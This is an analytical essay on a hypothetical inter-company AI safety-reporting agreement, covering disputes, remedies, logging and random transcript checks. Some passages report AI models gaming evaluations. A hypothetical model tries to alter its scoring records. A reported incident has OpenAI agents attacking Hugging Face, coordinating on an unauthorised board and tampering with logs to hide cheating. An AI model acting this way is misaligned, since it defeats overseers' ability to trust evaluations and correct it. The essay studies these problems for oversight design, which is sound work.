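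The last sentence of the fifth clause is there partly because SB 53 forbids contracts that stop certain employees from telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The draft should also copy the EU code's principle that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A developer that expects its partner's lawyers to use its reports as evidence of negligence will disclose as little as it can.

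Paying the evaluator is awkward because the EU code treats an outside evaluator as independent only if it has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. Alder and Birch could each pay half the fee for the whole term in advance, into an account that neither controls. Neither could then stop the money during an unwelcome inspection, but the evaluator might still hope for a renewal, so charitable or public funding would be better.

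Alder and Birch should also record how they arrived at the $25 million, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed sum that is out of proportion to the loss the parties could have expected.

The draft deliberately leaves out any promise that a developer's models are safe, which no arbitrator could check, and any promise to halt or slow training, which competition law might well forbid. Alder could read Birch's most frightening test result and release a similar model the next day without breaking the agreement, but it couldn't hide its own results on the same test.

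### They disagree about a test result

Alder's new model completes 14 of the 40 hacking tasks on the agreed list, up from 8 for its previous model. Alder reports the result on time. Birch's researchers think the jump is alarming, while Alder's think the new model was lucky.

Both views are reasonable. If the two models were equally capable, luck alone would produce a gap this large about 13 per cent of the time. Birch's researchers ask Alder to run both models on another 160 tasks. If the new model still completes 35 per cent and the old one 20 per cent, luck alone would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand times. Alder's researchers refuse, because the extra tasks would take several people away from other work.

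Birch has the score and the tasks, and it hears Alder's reasons in the committee, so it has everything it needs for this argument. An arbitrator could verify that Alder ran the test, reported the result and came to the meeting, but could not judge whether 14 out of 40 is alarming. The draft doesn't require a ruling on that.

The disagreement goes to the chief executives after seven days. If they can't settle it either, the evaluator runs the extra tasks. The EU code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most tests of this kind, so Birch should have an answer about six weeks after the committee took up the question. Many such disagreements would probably end sooner, since Alder gains little by refusing a test that the evaluator will run anyway.

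Alder owes no damages because it has done what it promised. This is the right outcome, because a financial penalty for a high score would give Alder's researchers a reason to propose easier tasks for next year's list.

Birch has no protection if Alder decides to release the model, which Alder may do during those six weeks or after the longer test confirms the jump. Birch can then look for the same ability in its own models, prepare its defences, or give notice that it is leaving the agreement. But if it left, it would lose its view of Alder's next model, so it would probably stay.

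The committee could try to prevent such arguments by setting an alert level in advance, say 16 tasks out of 40. This would help, but the committee would still need to use judgement, because a model with a true success rate of 45 per cent on such tasks would score below 16 about one time in five.

### A shared finding ends up in a product

Alder finds that its model completes 22 of the tasks rather than 14 when the testers have it keep a written plan and check each step. The EU code expects developers to use the best available techniques in such tests, and Alder includes this technique in its report. Three months later, Birch launches a coding assistant that keeps a very similar plan.

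Alder can see the product and the resemblance, but not how Birch came up with it. Birch says its engineers had the idea themselves, which is plausible because the two companies are so similar.

An arbitrator would have plenty of evidence. Computer records would show who opened Alder's report, and staff records would show whether any of them moved to the coding assistant within six months. Dated notes would show when Birch's engineers first tried the idea. If they tried it before Alder's report arrived, Alder loses. If a product engineer opened the report, Birch has broken the agreement even if it can show that the report made no difference.

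If the records show that a Birch manager passed the report to the product team, Birch owes $25 million and the arbitrator can order it to stop using the technique. Alder will probably give notice. In the Emisphere case, the court punished this kind of misuse even though one of the contracts didn't limit internal use, so a court should readily enforce a clause that does.

The remedy may still be too weak. If the assistant earns Birch an extra $100 million, Birch can afford the $25 million. An order to stop also comes too late if Birch has already trained a new model on work produced with the technique, because nobody can easily remove what the model learned. The agreement does little to stop a safety researcher who remembers the idea from mentioning it in casual conversation a year later.

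Alder could avoid most of this by giving the technique only to the evaluator, which would try it on Birch's models and tell Birch the scores. But Birch would then learn less about testing, and Alder would lose a chance to find out whether Birch can be trusted with something valuable.

### A punctual report leaves something out

Birch tests its next model on the 40 hacking tasks and accurately reports, two days early, that the model completed 12, which is below the alert level. The report does not mention that in three of the runs the model tried to change the records the testers use to calculate its score. The manager who signed the monthly statement knew about this and decided it was only a software problem.

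Alder receives a report that looks unremarkable and arrives on time. Its researchers have no reason to raise it in the committee, so the chief executives never hear of it and the evaluator never repeats the test. The procedure that handled the disagreement about Alder's score is useless here, because Alder doesn't know there is anything to disagree about.

This makes the omission the hardest of the three disputes. In Gilson and colleagues' terms, it is not observable, and it is not verifiable unless someone finds the transcripts. In the coding assistant dispute, Alder at least had a product to be suspicious of.

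If a former employee told Alder a year later, the breach itself would be easy to prove, because the first clause specifically covers attempts to deceive testers and the transcripts contain three. Without that wording, the arbitrator would have to decide whether an accurate score had misled Alder, which is much harder. But the committee can only name behaviour that somebody has thought of, and next year's models may do something that isn't on any list.

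It would be harder to prove that Birch hid the attempts knowingly. SB 53 has a similar difficulty because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Birch's manager would offer a similar defense about the software problem. An email expressing worry about how Alder would react might settle the question. Without such an email, Alder may recover only its provable costs, which could be close to nothing.

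A developer can report an incident incompletely without acting in bad faith. People first believed that one or two OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. An outside investigation found that about 700 had done so over six days in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company still hadn't disclosed some matters.

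Regulators have trouble getting complete reports too. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been. It also describes an open letter whose signatories complain that the act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Alder would have far less power over Birch than the Commission has over OpenAI or Anthropic.

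### Logs, random checks and access

Better logs would make the omission easier to find. Birch could number each test run before it starts and have its computers automatically copy the transcript to storage that only the evaluator controls. A gap in the numbers would then show that a run was missing. The evaluator could also compare the log with records of computer use to look for large tests that Birch never numbered.

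The models must not be able to change the logs either. The OpenAI agents tried to tamper with logs while trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheating, according to a summary of the outside investigation by Greenblatt (2026). The EU code also gives a reason to record things early. By the time a company notices a serious incident, the evidence may already be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented".

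Someone still has to read the transcripts. Suppose Birch produces 400 in a quarter, and three of them show the model changing its scores. The table shows the evaluator's chance of picking at least one of the three at random, and what a $25 million penalty is then worth as a deterrent.

| Transcripts read | Chance of finding at least one of the three | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 27% | $7 million |
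| 200 | 88% | $22 million |
| 400 | 100% | $25 million |

If reporting the attempts would cause a delay that costs Birch $10 million, reading 40 transcripts wouldn't deter a manager who thought only about money, but reading 200 would. This calculation overstates the deterrent because it assumes that the evaluator recognises the attempts when it reads them and can prove that Birch knowingly hid them. An AI model could read all 400 transcripts and pass the suspicious ones to a person, but the evaluator would need to check that the model doesn't miss the same things as Birch's own monitoring.

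Reading everything closely would take too much work for most incidents. METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones more deeply, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Alder and Birch could similarly run random checks every quarter and a full inspection when the checks find something bad.

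A full inspection needn't take long. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe an investigation that took a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. The draft could require the same statement from its evaluator, so that Alder would know whether Birch had censored the result. However, Greenblatt notes that OpenAI defined the period the investigation covered. Under the draft, the evaluator chooses the period, because a developer could otherwise leave out a week it didn't want examined.

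Interviews are the best way to find things that nobody wrote down. An engineer who wouldn't send Alder an email might answer a direct question from the evaluator. But the evaluator also needs protection if it reports an unwelcome answer. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the California law's protections against retaliation don't cover companies that provide evaluations. The advance payment and the six months' notice would give the evaluator some protection by contract, at least until the developers choose an evaluator for the next term.

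Closer inspection may lead researchers to write fewer notes, because they know outsiders will read them. Birch could also avoid an awkward finding by never running the test that would produce it. The committee can partly prevent this by fixing when each listed test must run, so that a skipped test leaves a gap in the log. But it can't schedule a test that only Birch's researchers have thought of.
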